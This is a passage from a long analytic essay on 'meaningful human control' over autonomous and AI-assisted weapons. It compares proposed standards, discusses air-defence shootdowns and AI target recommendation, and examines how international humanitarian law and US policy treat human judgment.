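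Article 36 admits this and gives the example of a weapon that attacks the individual vehicles in a group of fighting vehicles. If they are all within an area that the commander knows about, the attack may be reasonable. But if the vehicles spread out over a wider and wider area, about which she knows less and less, at some point she knows too little to assess whether the attack is lawful. Neither the law nor the list specifies that point.

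Horowitz and Scharre started instead from how soldiers, pilots and naval crews already use weapons. They took that use to be acceptable and asked what those uses had in common. They were partly responding to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which in 2014 had required commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre objected that nobody can call back a thrown rock. A definition that almost no attack in history meets can't explain what is new about autonomy.

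They found three components:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have sufficient information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. The weapon's design and testing, and the operators' training, ensure effective control over its use.

The next month, CNAS (2015), the Washington think tank behind their project, added that testing should take place in a realistic operating environment.

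The second component improves on a bare demand for "adequate" information by requiring that the operator know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. But that includes judging whether civilian harm would be excessive, and the two inspectors may disagree about how much she must know to do so. For the third component, they can check test results and training records, but not whether control is "effective". Horowitz and Scharre called the components "merely a starting point" in a summary for Just Security.

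However, their method requires a definition to count every weapon in uncontroversial use as controlled, so the definition can never show that people have accepted one of those weapons too readily.

### Different rules for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini think any single standard will be too loose for some weapons and too strict for others. The Dutch government, for example, was satisfied if commanders exercised control when planning an attack. That could leave a loitering munition unsupervised for hours while the scene below it changes. But a rule against all autonomy would forbid Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets.

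They would instead have states write "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where the army will use it and how it works. The "then" part assigns one of five levels of control, which they adapted from Noel Sharkey:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a human must approve it.
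4. A program selects and attacks the target, and a human supervises with a veto.
5. A program selects and attacks the target with no further human involvement.

Armies would have to use level 1 or 2 unless states had agreed on an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest level 4 only for defensive systems that attack objects rather than people. For weapons aimed at people, they would allow level 3 in places without civilians, such as some deserts or parts of the high seas. They prefer level 3 to level 4 there because someone should check whether anyone under attack has surrendered or is wounded.

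The five levels are the easiest part of these lists to check, since an inspector can establish from a weapon's design whether it fires without approval. The conditions for an exception are less clear. One of the model rules applies in "a sufficiently structured scenario", and a desert that herders cross twice a month may or may not be one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would leave such questions to international agreement, which is a reasonable way to handle cases nobody foresaw. Once the strict default was in force, a deadlock would also leave it in place, whereas today, if CCW states fail to agree, no new rule restricts anyone. States would first have to agree on the default, however.

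The levels specify who acts last but not what that person knows. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is at level 3, and so is an officer who studies each target for an hour. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add requirements about the quality of human involvement. Operators should get sufficient information in a form they can understand, including an explanation of why the machine proposed a target, and their training should cover the machine's weaknesses. These additions are necessary, but they reintroduce the word "sufficient", which the numbered levels seemed to avoid.

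### Lists for engineers and operators

In *Meaningful human control*, Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues in Delft tried to turn tracking and tracing into four properties that engineers can design for. One of their examples is hiring software that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidates learn how the software arrived at a score.

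The first property is an explicit statement of the situations in which the system may operate, covering what it ought to do as well as what it can do. The second is that people and software have compatible representations of the task and of each other's limits. In the hiring case, the software's representation of "competence" would need to match what the people mean by it. The third is that people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. The fourth is a link from each of the system's actions to the people whose decisions led to it, who must have been aware of their responsibility.

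The third property amounts to an ordering, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A manager who makes the final hiring decisions has full authority. But if she signs off on scores she can't interpret, she lacks the ability to use that authority well, and the ordering is violated. It is also violated for the C-RAM operator, who has a veto but no time to use it sensibly. The ordering helps identify moral crumple zones, where someone's responsibility exceeds their ability. Ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit, though, so the ordering can't be calculated and works best in extreme cases.

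The fourth property is easier to check because inspectors can look for a log that links the system's actions to human decisions. It takes judgment to decide whether the representations in the second property are "appropriate". Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary, but say that each comes in degrees and that a system could have all four without being fully under meaningful human control. They would decide how much is enough by closely studying each context.

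Researchers on automated driving have produced a score. Calvert describes a model that identifies the people who might influence a car and evaluates how far each can exert meaningful control. A score makes it easier to compare two designs, but someone still has to decide what score is high enough.

Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) combines the common ground in existing proposals into one framework for weapons. Its main parts are awareness, "weaponeering" (choosing and setting up a weapon for a particular target), control of the context, predictability and accountability. In Kwik's account, awareness guides the choice of weapon and the control of the context. Awareness and context control together make prediction possible, and accountability depends on the other parts.

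This order helps to locate a failure. Kwik distinguishes three ways awareness can go wrong: a person may not understand the system, trust it too much, or not know enough about the surroundings. Suppose the commander with the loitering munition does not know that the enemy has moved its radar next to a clinic. A recent photograph might help her, but more training on the munition will not. Kwik's standard for awareness includes a "thorough understanding" of the weapon, so the inspectors could still disagree about what counts as thorough. Calvert also objects that the framework concentrates on the operator and neglects other people who influence the weapon from further away.

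| Proposal | What inspectors could check | Where a judgment of "enough" returns |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Target profile, search area and duration, human activation | "Timely" intervention, "sufficient" knowledge of the context |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Test results, training records | "Sufficient" information, "effective" control |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Level of control, type of target | "Sufficiently structured" surroundings, "sufficient" information |
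| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Written limits on use, logs of decisions | "Appropriate" representations, the degree of each property |
| Kwik | Choice of weapon, limits on its use | "Thorough" understanding |

### Air defence with a minute to decide

Air defence is a hard case because operators have little time to decide, and both firing and holding fire can kill people. At least 89 militaries have air defence systems. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 such systems and examined in detail four that had brought down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. They conclude that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision as machines have taken over more tasks, and that the roles left to humans are "minimal but impossibly complex".

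One of their cases is the Patriot system. In March 2003, a battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men aboard. Britain's Ministry of Defence reported in a 2004 summary of its inquiry that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

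The crew clearly lacked one of the four elements on Article 36's list. They made a judgment and acted on it, but their information about the target was false. Kwik's framework suggests this was because they trusted the system too much, which is one of his three failures of awareness.

Horowitz and Scharre's components are harder to apply. The crew's decision was conscious, but it is doubtful that it was informed. Horowitz and Scharre nonetheless count human-supervised air defences in general as meaningfully controlled, because people set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and can switch it off. They note that at least 30 countries have such systems and that few people have questioned them in decades. Yet they also use the Patriot shootdowns as their example of an accountability gap. These positions are compatible if a type of weapon can normally be under control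 without being so every time it is used. But then uncontroversial use is only weak evidence that anyone controls a given shot.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's rules have a different problem. They depend on the type of target, so they give a crew little help when it relies on the machine to identify that target. The rules would let a defensive system operate under a human veto if it attacks only objects. That covers a Patriot firing at missiles but not one firing at an aircraft with people in it, and in 2003 a Patriot mistook an aircraft for a missile. States could require human approval wherever friendly or civilian aircraft might be flying. That would probably be wise, but the Patriot crew did have a decision to make in 2003 and still fired.

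Bode and Watts propose three conditions. Operators need to understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation well enough, and be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting them. Bode and Watts want states to write these conditions into law as hard boundaries. They consider the interaction between human and machine at the moment of use more decisive than control at earlier stages such as development.

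A Patriot crew with a minute to decide and better training might meet these conditions. The C-RAM operator could not, because nobody can scrutinise a targeting decision in half a second. Unless states made an exception for him, they would have to slow the gun down or switch it off, and soldiers on the base might die. It seems better to accept that his control over each shot is nominal, and to ask whether other people have enough control over where the gun operates and which aircraft may fly nearby.

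The Patriot crew had 120 times as long as the C-RAM operator, but the extra time did not produce good control. The inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Waiting might well have saved the aircraft, but mainly because the system would have had time to correct its own error. To find the error themselves, the crew would have needed another source of information and some reason to doubt the system.

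Bode and Watts also think that decades of using such systems have quietly changed what people regard as an appropriate human role. If they are right, this is a serious objection to deriving a standard from current practice, as Horowitz and Scharre did, because practice may already have lowered the standard. Bode and Watts chose four systems for close study because each had been involved in a disaster, so their evidence is better at showing how supervision fails than how often it does. It cannot show how many mistaken attacks other operators have stopped.

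### Twenty seconds for each target

In the second hard case, software recommends targets and an analyst approves or rejects them. The software cannot fire at anything itself. Militaries seem to be using AI more and more in targeting decisions, according to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*.

The best-known account of such a system concerns Lavender, which marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that analysts often spent only about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a strike, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers reportedly knew, however, that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

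If the account is accurate, the arrangement formally satisfies several of the proposed requirements. A human approves every attack, which is level 3 on Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale and higher than they would require for Iron Dome. The decision is conscious and logged, and the analyst counts as "in the loop."

But checking that a target is male can catch only one kind of error. If the system has confused two men with the same name, or a fighter with his brother, the check won't reveal it. The analyst's control over those errors would be nominal even if the same check took ten minutes. On the other hand, 20 seconds might be enough for an officer who had already spent a week on the file and only needed to confirm that nothing had changed. So a minimum review time, though easy to enforce, would not ensure much unless the rule also specified what the analyst has to find out.

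The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026), writing in *Ethics and Information Technology*, thinks such software can threaten human control more than autonomous weapons do. He calls it "will-offloading" when people defer to the machine instead of deciding for themselves. Seeing the machine's recommendation first encourages this, because it frames everything the analyst considers afterwards, and she may assume that the machine has taken more information into account than she could. Wood concludes that someone who simply defers is not meaningfully controlling anything, even if she makes every final choice.

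### What evidence on oversight can show

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust machines too much. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, and some had a computer aid that was usually but not always right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Students with the aid also followed some of its wrong instructions, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it.

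This shows that a person can have the right information in front of her and miss it because a machine is also monitoring. It does not establish how trained officers behave in a war, but it means an army can't assume that adding a human to a machine combines the strengths of both.

In a 2022 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and compared what they required of people with research on how people use algorithmic advice. The evidence suggested that people are mostly unable to do what the policies require. Green also argued that the policies can make things worse, because the promise of oversight lends legitimacy to faulty algorithms. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show that its form of oversight works before relying on that oversight.

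An army could run such a test by planting known errors among the machine's suggestions. Let *e* be the share of suggestions that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong suggestions that the analyst rejects, and *f* the share of correct ones that she rejects. The share of wrong targets among those she approves is then:

*e*(1 − *h*) / [*e*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

If *h* equals *f*, this reduces to *e*, and her review has made the approved list no more accurate. Suppose that the machine makes 1,000 suggestions and 100 of them are wrong:

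| Analyst | Wrong suggestions rejected | Correct suggestions rejected | Wrong share of approved targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 10% |
| Rejects one in ten at random | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10% |
| Catches most errors | 60 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 4.7% |
| Catches nearly all errors | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 1.2% |

The second analyst's control is just as nominal as the first's, even though she overrules the machine 100 times. A high approval rate doesn't prove that control is nominal, because a careful analyst would approve almost everything from a machine that was almost always right. Real control depends on whether the analyst's rejections fall on the machine's errors.

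Tests of this kind can show that control is nominal, and both inspectors would have to accept that result, but the tests do not establish how much control is enough. The third analyst clearly contributes something, but she still approves 40 attacks on the wrong people, and whether that is tolerable cannot be determined from the figures. The figures also measure only how well an analyst prevents errors. Someone who cares mainly about dignity would want to know how the fourth analyst thinks about the 810 people she was right to approve as targets.

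### A ban in disguise?

Wood mainly criticises the demand for human control over "individual attacks". If this means that a person must direct or oversee each strike as it happens, no weapon that selects its own targets could satisfy it. The demand would then ban such weapons, though it looks like a condition for using them. It would also prohibit many missile defences that few people object to, and perhaps shells that split into several warheads, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions in which each warhead will strike.

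Wood argues that people can exercise control in advance instead. He describes an anti-tank weapon that recognizes tanks by radar, sound and ground vibrations, but can't reliably distinguish them from bulldozers or farm machinery. Its commander can keep it away from building sites, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. She can require several sensors to detect a tank before it fires, and give it a list of markings that identify what it must not attack. Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh between the "firing loop", in which a weapon carries out rules, and the "policy loop", in which people set them. In his view, meaningful control requires a human only in the policy loop. A weapon that does what its commander intended, within limits she understands, is "will-extending".

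The charge of a disguised ban fits Human Rights Watch, except that it openly wrote that only a ban could guarantee meaningful human control. The charge fits Article 36 less well. In 2016 Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several strikes on several objects, as long as the attack has some boundary in space, time or concept. It worried that armies would stretch the word "attack" until a single legal judgment covered what used to be a whole operation. Wood also wants narrow limits on place and time, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field. So Article 36 and Wood mostly disagree about how large an attack can be before one decision no longer covers it, and neither gives a figure.

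Wood's own standard is also less definite than it first appears. He writes that a man who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control over his gun, though not over where the bullets land, and is using that control with gross negligence. Later he says that control requires competence, which means knowing a system well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do. The blind shooter does not meet that requirement. If the first passage is right, a commander could have meaningful control over a weapon that roams freely and never reports back, as long as she knew what she was launching. The second passage is more plausible, but it depends on what someone can "reasonably" foresee.

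Wood's claim that autonomous weapons and decision support differ in kind faces a similar difficulty. A commander might accept whatever search area her planning software proposes, and so offload her will as much as any analyst does. An analyst might write down her own assessment before she sees the machine's. Wood grants that design and training make a large difference. The distinction is therefore a good way to classify how people work with machines, but less useful for classifying the machines themselves.

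### Replacing the term

Some scholars would rather start from what armed forces do than from a definition. According to Calvert, Merel Ekelhof argues in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the context in which people apply them. In practice, she argues, control is distributed across many people, not all of whom have a direct link to the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre describe a typical case in which lawyers, staff and commanders choose and approve a fixed target, a pilot carries out the strike, and sensors and computers find the target and guide the bomb. An investigator who asked only what the pilot controlled would miss most of the decisions that mattered.

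This improves on lists that consider only the operator, but each person may control a small part while nobody understands the whole. Article 36 accepts that information may come from many people and machines, but insists that it come together somewhere that someone can make an informed judgment. Tracing has a similar requirement. Military practice can also be bad, as the Patriot crew's training was, so describing how control is distributed does not show that there is enough of it.

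*Meaningful Human Command*, by Adam Hepworth and colleagues in Australia, proposes replacing "control" with "command". They think "control" implies that machines have little autonomy and that humans manage them in detail, which will become impractical as armies use more robots per soldier. Their model is mission command, which goes back to the Prussian army. A commander states her intent, the limits and the risk she will accept, and trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve the aim.

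Inspectors could easily check some of this by reading the orders. But mission command depends on mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative, and Hepworth and colleagues answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant who receives a foolish order can question it, and a court can punish him if he commits a crime while carrying it out. A loitering munition can neither question an order nor be punished. Its commander would still have to decide how much initiative to allow something that cannot share responsibility for the result, and replacing "control" with "command" gives her no more guidance on that decision.

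A new term is useful if it makes drafters specify something they had left out. Ekelhof's approach requires them to specify who takes part in a decision, and "command" requires them to specify what orders those people gave. Drafters who adopted both would still have to decide how many wrong targets an analyst may approve and how sure a Patriot crew must be before firing.

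## Whether the law of war already requires human control

No treaty in international humanitarian law uses the phrase "meaningful human control". Many lawyers nonetheless think the law already requires armies to exercise something like it, because they could not otherwise obey existing rules. If so, a general who launches a weapon without adequate control breaks the law today, whatever the CCW decides.

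The question also matters to companies, because a supplier that agrees to "any lawful use" of its AI models depends on the law, and on the government's own policy, to keep people in control. In 2026 the US administration moved to make AI suppliers accept those terms, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

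### From duties to control

The usual derivation starts from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Three of its articles matter most:

- Article 48 contains the duty of distinction.
- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and disproportionate attacks. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, such as those with a weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.
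- Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose weapons and tactics that minimize civilian harm. Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.

The United States, Israel and India have not joined the Protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) considers these core rules to be customary law, which binds every state. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), contains the fullest recent version of the derivation, which amounts to four steps:

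1. The duties bind people. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so they can comply only through what people decide and do.
2. A person can fulfil the duties only if she can anticipate an attack's effects and limit them.
3. Being able to anticipate and limit those effects is a kind of control over them.
4. Therefore a lawful attack requires human control over its effects.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. Step 2 is also strong, since people can't judge whether the expected harm is excessive if they have no idea what to expect. The ICRC compares using a weapon that its user can't understand or predict to "blind firing". It concludes that weapons that keep learning after activation would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and it has similar doubts about complex swarms.

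Step 3 fits the ICRC's earlier account (2021), which traces the loss of human control to the difficulty of anticipating and limiting what these weapons do. But many campaigners want more than control over effects. A commander could anticipate and limit a weapon's effects before launch and then stop supervising it. The argument does not require anyone to approve each target or to think about the people who will die.

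The user of an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. In the ICRC's view, the user must therefore assess, when activating the weapon, every strike it might make over the whole area and period of its operation, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. That is possible only within tight limits. Tanks, radars and warships are military objectives "by nature" and will probably still be military objectives when the weapon detects them. A hotel that houses troops is a military objective only while they are there. People can change status within seconds, by surrendering or losing consciousness, and a sensor may not recognize either. States also disagree on what a white flag means. Belgium and France take it as surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

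Governments accept the general conclusion, at least in words. The CCW expert group's 2026 report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But this general conclusion leaves open how much control is required. The commander with the loitering munition can foresee that the radar crew might park beside a clinic, and she estimates a 3% chance of this in each half hour. She has to take that risk into account, but the Protocol doesn't specify how high it must be before she has to stop.

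### One attack or six?

Most of these duties apply to each "attack", so the control a commander must exercise depends on what counts as one. Article 49 defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary", which doesn't settle whether six strikes by one weapon are one attack or six. The ICRC thinks that a separate attack occurs each time the weapon selects and engages a target, and that all of these attacks begin when a human activates the weapon. It cites the CCW's rules on landmines as a precedent for this early starting point, since several of them apply as soon as soldiers lay the mine.

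Suppose a weapon will strike six radars. There are no civilians near five of them, but the sixth strike will probably kill eight civilians. If each strike counts as a separate attack, the commander has to weigh eight deaths against the destruction of one radar, and she may have to leave that radar out. If all six strikes count as one attack, she weighs the eight deaths against the collapse of the enemy's air defences, and the deaths may no longer be excessive.

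Britain, France, Germany and several other states have long held that military advantage should be assessed for an attack as a whole. The ICRC partly accepts this. In its view, strikes on radars can be judged in light of a larger operation if together they serve to destroy one air defence system, but the advantages of unrelated strikes cannot be combined merely because the same weapon carries them out. Two lawyers could therefore agree that a human must judge every attack but disagree about whether this commander must make one judgment or six.

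### Does the law care who decides?

The opposing view is that the law of war prescribes results and leaves armies free to choose how they reach decisions. The American position comes close to this. In a submission that Masoud Zamani quotes in his article for the Lieber Institute, the United States wrote that "some functions might be better performed by a computer than a human being". Suppose that human spotters mistake a bus for a troop carrier five times in a hundred and a munition does so once. Requiring human spotters would then kill more of the civilians the law is meant to protect. Article 57's duty to choose the less harmful means might even require using the munition.

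This view is wrong as an account of the whole law, because Article 57 regulates conduct. A commander who makes every feasible check and hits a school by mistake has not necessarily broken the law, while one who fires without checking has broken it even if she happens to hit only soldiers. Proportionality likewise depends on the harm that attackers could expect, not on how many people die.

This objection does not defeat a more careful version of the argument, in which the law requires people to take care but leaves open when and with what tools they exercise their judgment. On this reading, a commander could base her expectations on thorough trials and decide before launch.

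The ICRC answers that some legal judgments depend too much on context to program into a target profile. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may be a lawful target while he does it. A sensor that matches shapes or heat cannot tell the two apart. This is a strong objection to the weapons armies have now, but it is partly a prediction about machines, so better AI could weaken it. It would hold permanently only if the law meant *human* judgment by definition, and the governments that wrote the Protocol in 1977 had no reason to consider any other kind.

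An army must cancel an attack when its illegality "becomes apparent", but that may never happen if the weapon sends back no information and nobody is watching. According to the ICRC, an army can't use its choice of an autonomous weapon to excuse a missing precaution if another available weapon would have made the precaution feasible. Where human intervention would reduce civilian harm, the commander may have to choose a weapon that permits it.

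That seems right, but the commander must prefer the supervised weapon only because fewer civilians are likely to die. If the supervisor were so hurried that he stopped more lawful strikes than unlawful ones and increased the danger to civilians, the same duty might favour using the weapon without him. So the law on precautions supports human intervention where there is reason to think it will protect civilians.

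An arrangement that keeps a human in the loop can also violate Article 57. If the press account of Lavender is accurate, the analysts' brief checks seem unlikely to meet the article's requirement to do everything feasible to verify a target.

### Weapons reviews and public conscience

Article 36 of the Protocol, from which the campaign group took its name, requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can't do this if they can't predict how the weapon will behave, so the duty gives armies a reason to keep their weapons understandable. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets. Under that rule, a weapon that retrained itself every night would be almost impossible to keep in service lawfully.

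However, a review only applies existing rules. If no rule requires meaningful human control, a reviewer cannot reject a weapon for lacking it. States also review their own weapons, seldom publish the results, and consider only normal or expected use. A munition that passes because its makers intend it for open desert may still be used in a town. The ICRC calls reviews essential but no substitute for international limits.

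The Martens Clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, might reach further. It keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that treaties do not cover. The Protocol repeats the clause in modern form, and Human Rights Watch invoked it against fully autonomous weapons in 2012. The clause suits the objection from dignity, which the duties in Articles 48, 51 and 57 do not capture.

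Relying on the clause poses three difficulties. First, by its own wording it applies to cases that treaties do not cover, and the Protocol already regulates attacks with any weapon. Second, lawyers disagree about whether the clause creates duties of its own or only restates that customary law still binds states. Third, public conscience is hard to measure. People may answer a poll about "killer robots" differently from one about weapons expected to kill fewer civilians.

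States' behaviour suggests that they do not treat the clause as a ban. The International Court of Justice cited it in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, yet could not conclude that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance. In 1995, before any army had fielded lasers designed to blind soldiers, governments wrote a specific protocol to the CCW to ban them. Revulsion helped produce that treaty, and the clause may be a good reason to negotiate another, but the clause is weak evidence that the prohibition already exists.

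### Existing law as a floor

Some commentators have argued that customary law already requires meaningful human control, because many states endorse the phrase and few oppose it. Rebecca Crootof discussed this claim in her 2016 essay but noted that the states using the phrase disagree about what it requires. She proposed that existing humanitarian law should set the minimum for any interpretation. Governments could interpret the phrase as requiring more than the law of war does, but they could not use it to justify less protection.

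Of her imaginary states, State Z thinks the original programming is enough, and the floor excludes that view for any weapon whose user can't anticipate where it will strike. The floor does not decide between State X, which wants a human to approve each action, and State Y, which wants oversight and a veto, because either arrangement might satisfy the law in a particular attack. It also means that a state that insisted on a human decision, knowing this would make strikes less accurate, could not cite the phrase "meaningful human control" to excuse the additional deaths.

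The proposal sensibly rules out the weakest readings of "meaningful." But the minimum it sets depends on states agreeing about what the law requires, and the ICRC concedes that they disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing rules.

A 2024 report by the UN Secretary-General listed elements of human control drawn from states' submissions. People should have sufficient information, be able to restrict targets, area and duration, and be able to change the mission or switch the system off. They should also be able to exercise judgment "to the extent required by international humanitarian law" (IHL). In an article for the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy, Zamani asks whether this last item refers only to existing rules or anticipates new ones. If it refers only to existing rules, a commander can't learn from the list how much judgment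 the law requires, because the list refers her back to the law. The draft UN text of July 2026 was circular in the same way, since it prohibited the use of systems whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit "as required by IHL".

Zamani also objects that the list mixes legal aims with technical features. Some munitions can't be recalled after launch, yet it is fairly easy to establish who launched them. Software that plans a whole operation might have an off switch and still leave a wide gap between any human decision and the eventual strike. He concludes that "meaningful human control" works better as a framework for how governments design, review and regulate weapons than as a test for soldiers in battle. That may be the right use for it, but governments would still need a threshold, because a reviewer has to decide whether a weapon passes.

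### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012, US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 has required designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. People must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they may do so before launch and need not control it manually.

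The directive sets testing and approval requirements but bans no weapon outright. Michael Horowitz, who had written about human control with Paul Scharre, headed the responsible policy office when the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. He said at the time that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Testers must check that a weapon works against realistic adversaries. They must also check that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise stops or asks for further input. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, they must test it again. Senior officials must approve the weapons the directive covers before formal development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review for urgent military need.

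Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version makes clear what an "appropriate level" of judgment is or who will determine it. The first complaint is fair. The senior review partly addresses the second, but the officials who conduct it work in the department that wants the weapon.

An officer can also exercise judgment without control, as when she thinks hard about whether to launch a weapon whose behaviour she has no means of limiting. The derivation from the Protocol requires both, because someone has to form a sound expectation of the weapon's effects and be able to keep them within bounds. The directive's limits on time and area help keep those effects within bounds, so in practice it requires more control than its best-known phrase suggests.

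Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani describe the US position in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). US delegates argue that existing law requires human judgment for distinction, proportionality and precautions, and that commanders and operators remain accountable. They add that fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies who do not accept them. This may be a reason not to make new law, but it does not affect what existing law requires. Mako and Al-Thani think that flexible judgment can quickly become nominal when operators face large numbers of AI-generated targets, as reports from Gaza suggest. They recommend minimum review procedures and stricter control requirements for high-risk functions.

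The directive is policy, so an administration can rewrite it without amending a treaty. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The relevant paragraph of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and does not mention human judgment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle. CSIS wants the new version to count a whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours a more modest update.

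The deadline passed without a published revision. The government had still not released one in late September, Tan Jingjing (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a dispatch for the Chinese news agency Xinhua based on a *Washington Post* report. No release had come to light by the start of December. A Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing procedures into law. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill also refers to human judgment but does not detail what that judgment would look like.

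The delay matters for the "any lawful use" contracts. Mako and Al-Thani report that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon referred to existing policy requirements for human control. If the agreement follows the policy as it changes, a new directive could alter the human control that the agreement requires.

### Who gives a standard its content?

Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 km/h, is mostly settled before anyone applies it. A standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves more for a judge or official to decide. Rules are easier to check, but they forbid some harmless conduct and permit some that is dangerous. Standards can fit each case better, but people learn what they require only as decisions accumulate. One reason to use standards is that lawmakers can't foresee every case, as Hart argued in his discussion of open texture.

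"Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment" are standards, like "reasonable" and "excessive". Courts have worked out much of what "reasonable care" means over a great many cases, and they can find that common practice falls short of it. In 1932 an American appeals court held a tugboat company responsible for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios.

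Courts have done less to clarify proportionality. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, trying a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. This test specifies whose viewpoint and what information count, but it sets no ratio of deaths to military advantage. Armies supply most of the remaining guidance through legal advice, manuals, training and rules of engagement.

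Judges have developed tests for one kind of control, that of a state over an armed group. In 1986 the International Court of Justice asked whether the United States had "effective control" over the operations of the contra rebels in Nicaragua. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, and in 2007 the International Court reaffirmed its own test. Lawyers still disagree about which is better, but courts have applied both in decided cases.

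Nothing comparable has happened to meaningful human control. No binding treaty contains the phrase, so no court has had to develop case law on it, and governments can't learn much from weapons reviews that other governments keep to themselves. The ICRC finds that armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and that operators supervise almost all of these weapons in real time and can intervene. A tribunal could treat this as evidence of what careful armies do. But the ICRC also warns in the same paper that armies are loosening these constraints, and unless someone can rule that common practice isn't careful enough, as the court did in the tugboat case, the standard may loosen too.

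States can also replace part of a standard with rules, as they did for landmines. They restricted mines in 1980, tightened the restrictions in 1996, and in 1997 most of them agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts a munition from its ban if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten submunitions, each of which detects and engages a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself electronically. Some sensor-fused shells meet these conditions. States have therefore already set a numerical limit on weapons that find their own targets, though they did so to prevent indiscriminate effects over an area, not to preserve human control.

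The ICRC wants rules of this sort for autonomous weapons, including a ban on those that target people and a requirement that the rest target only military objectives by nature. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes such limits as "additional and complementary to existing IHL" and urges states not to adopt a text that merely restates the law. The ICRC has worked out the derivation most fully, but it does not expect existing law to supply all the limits it considers necessary.

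## How states have negotiated the wording at the United Nations
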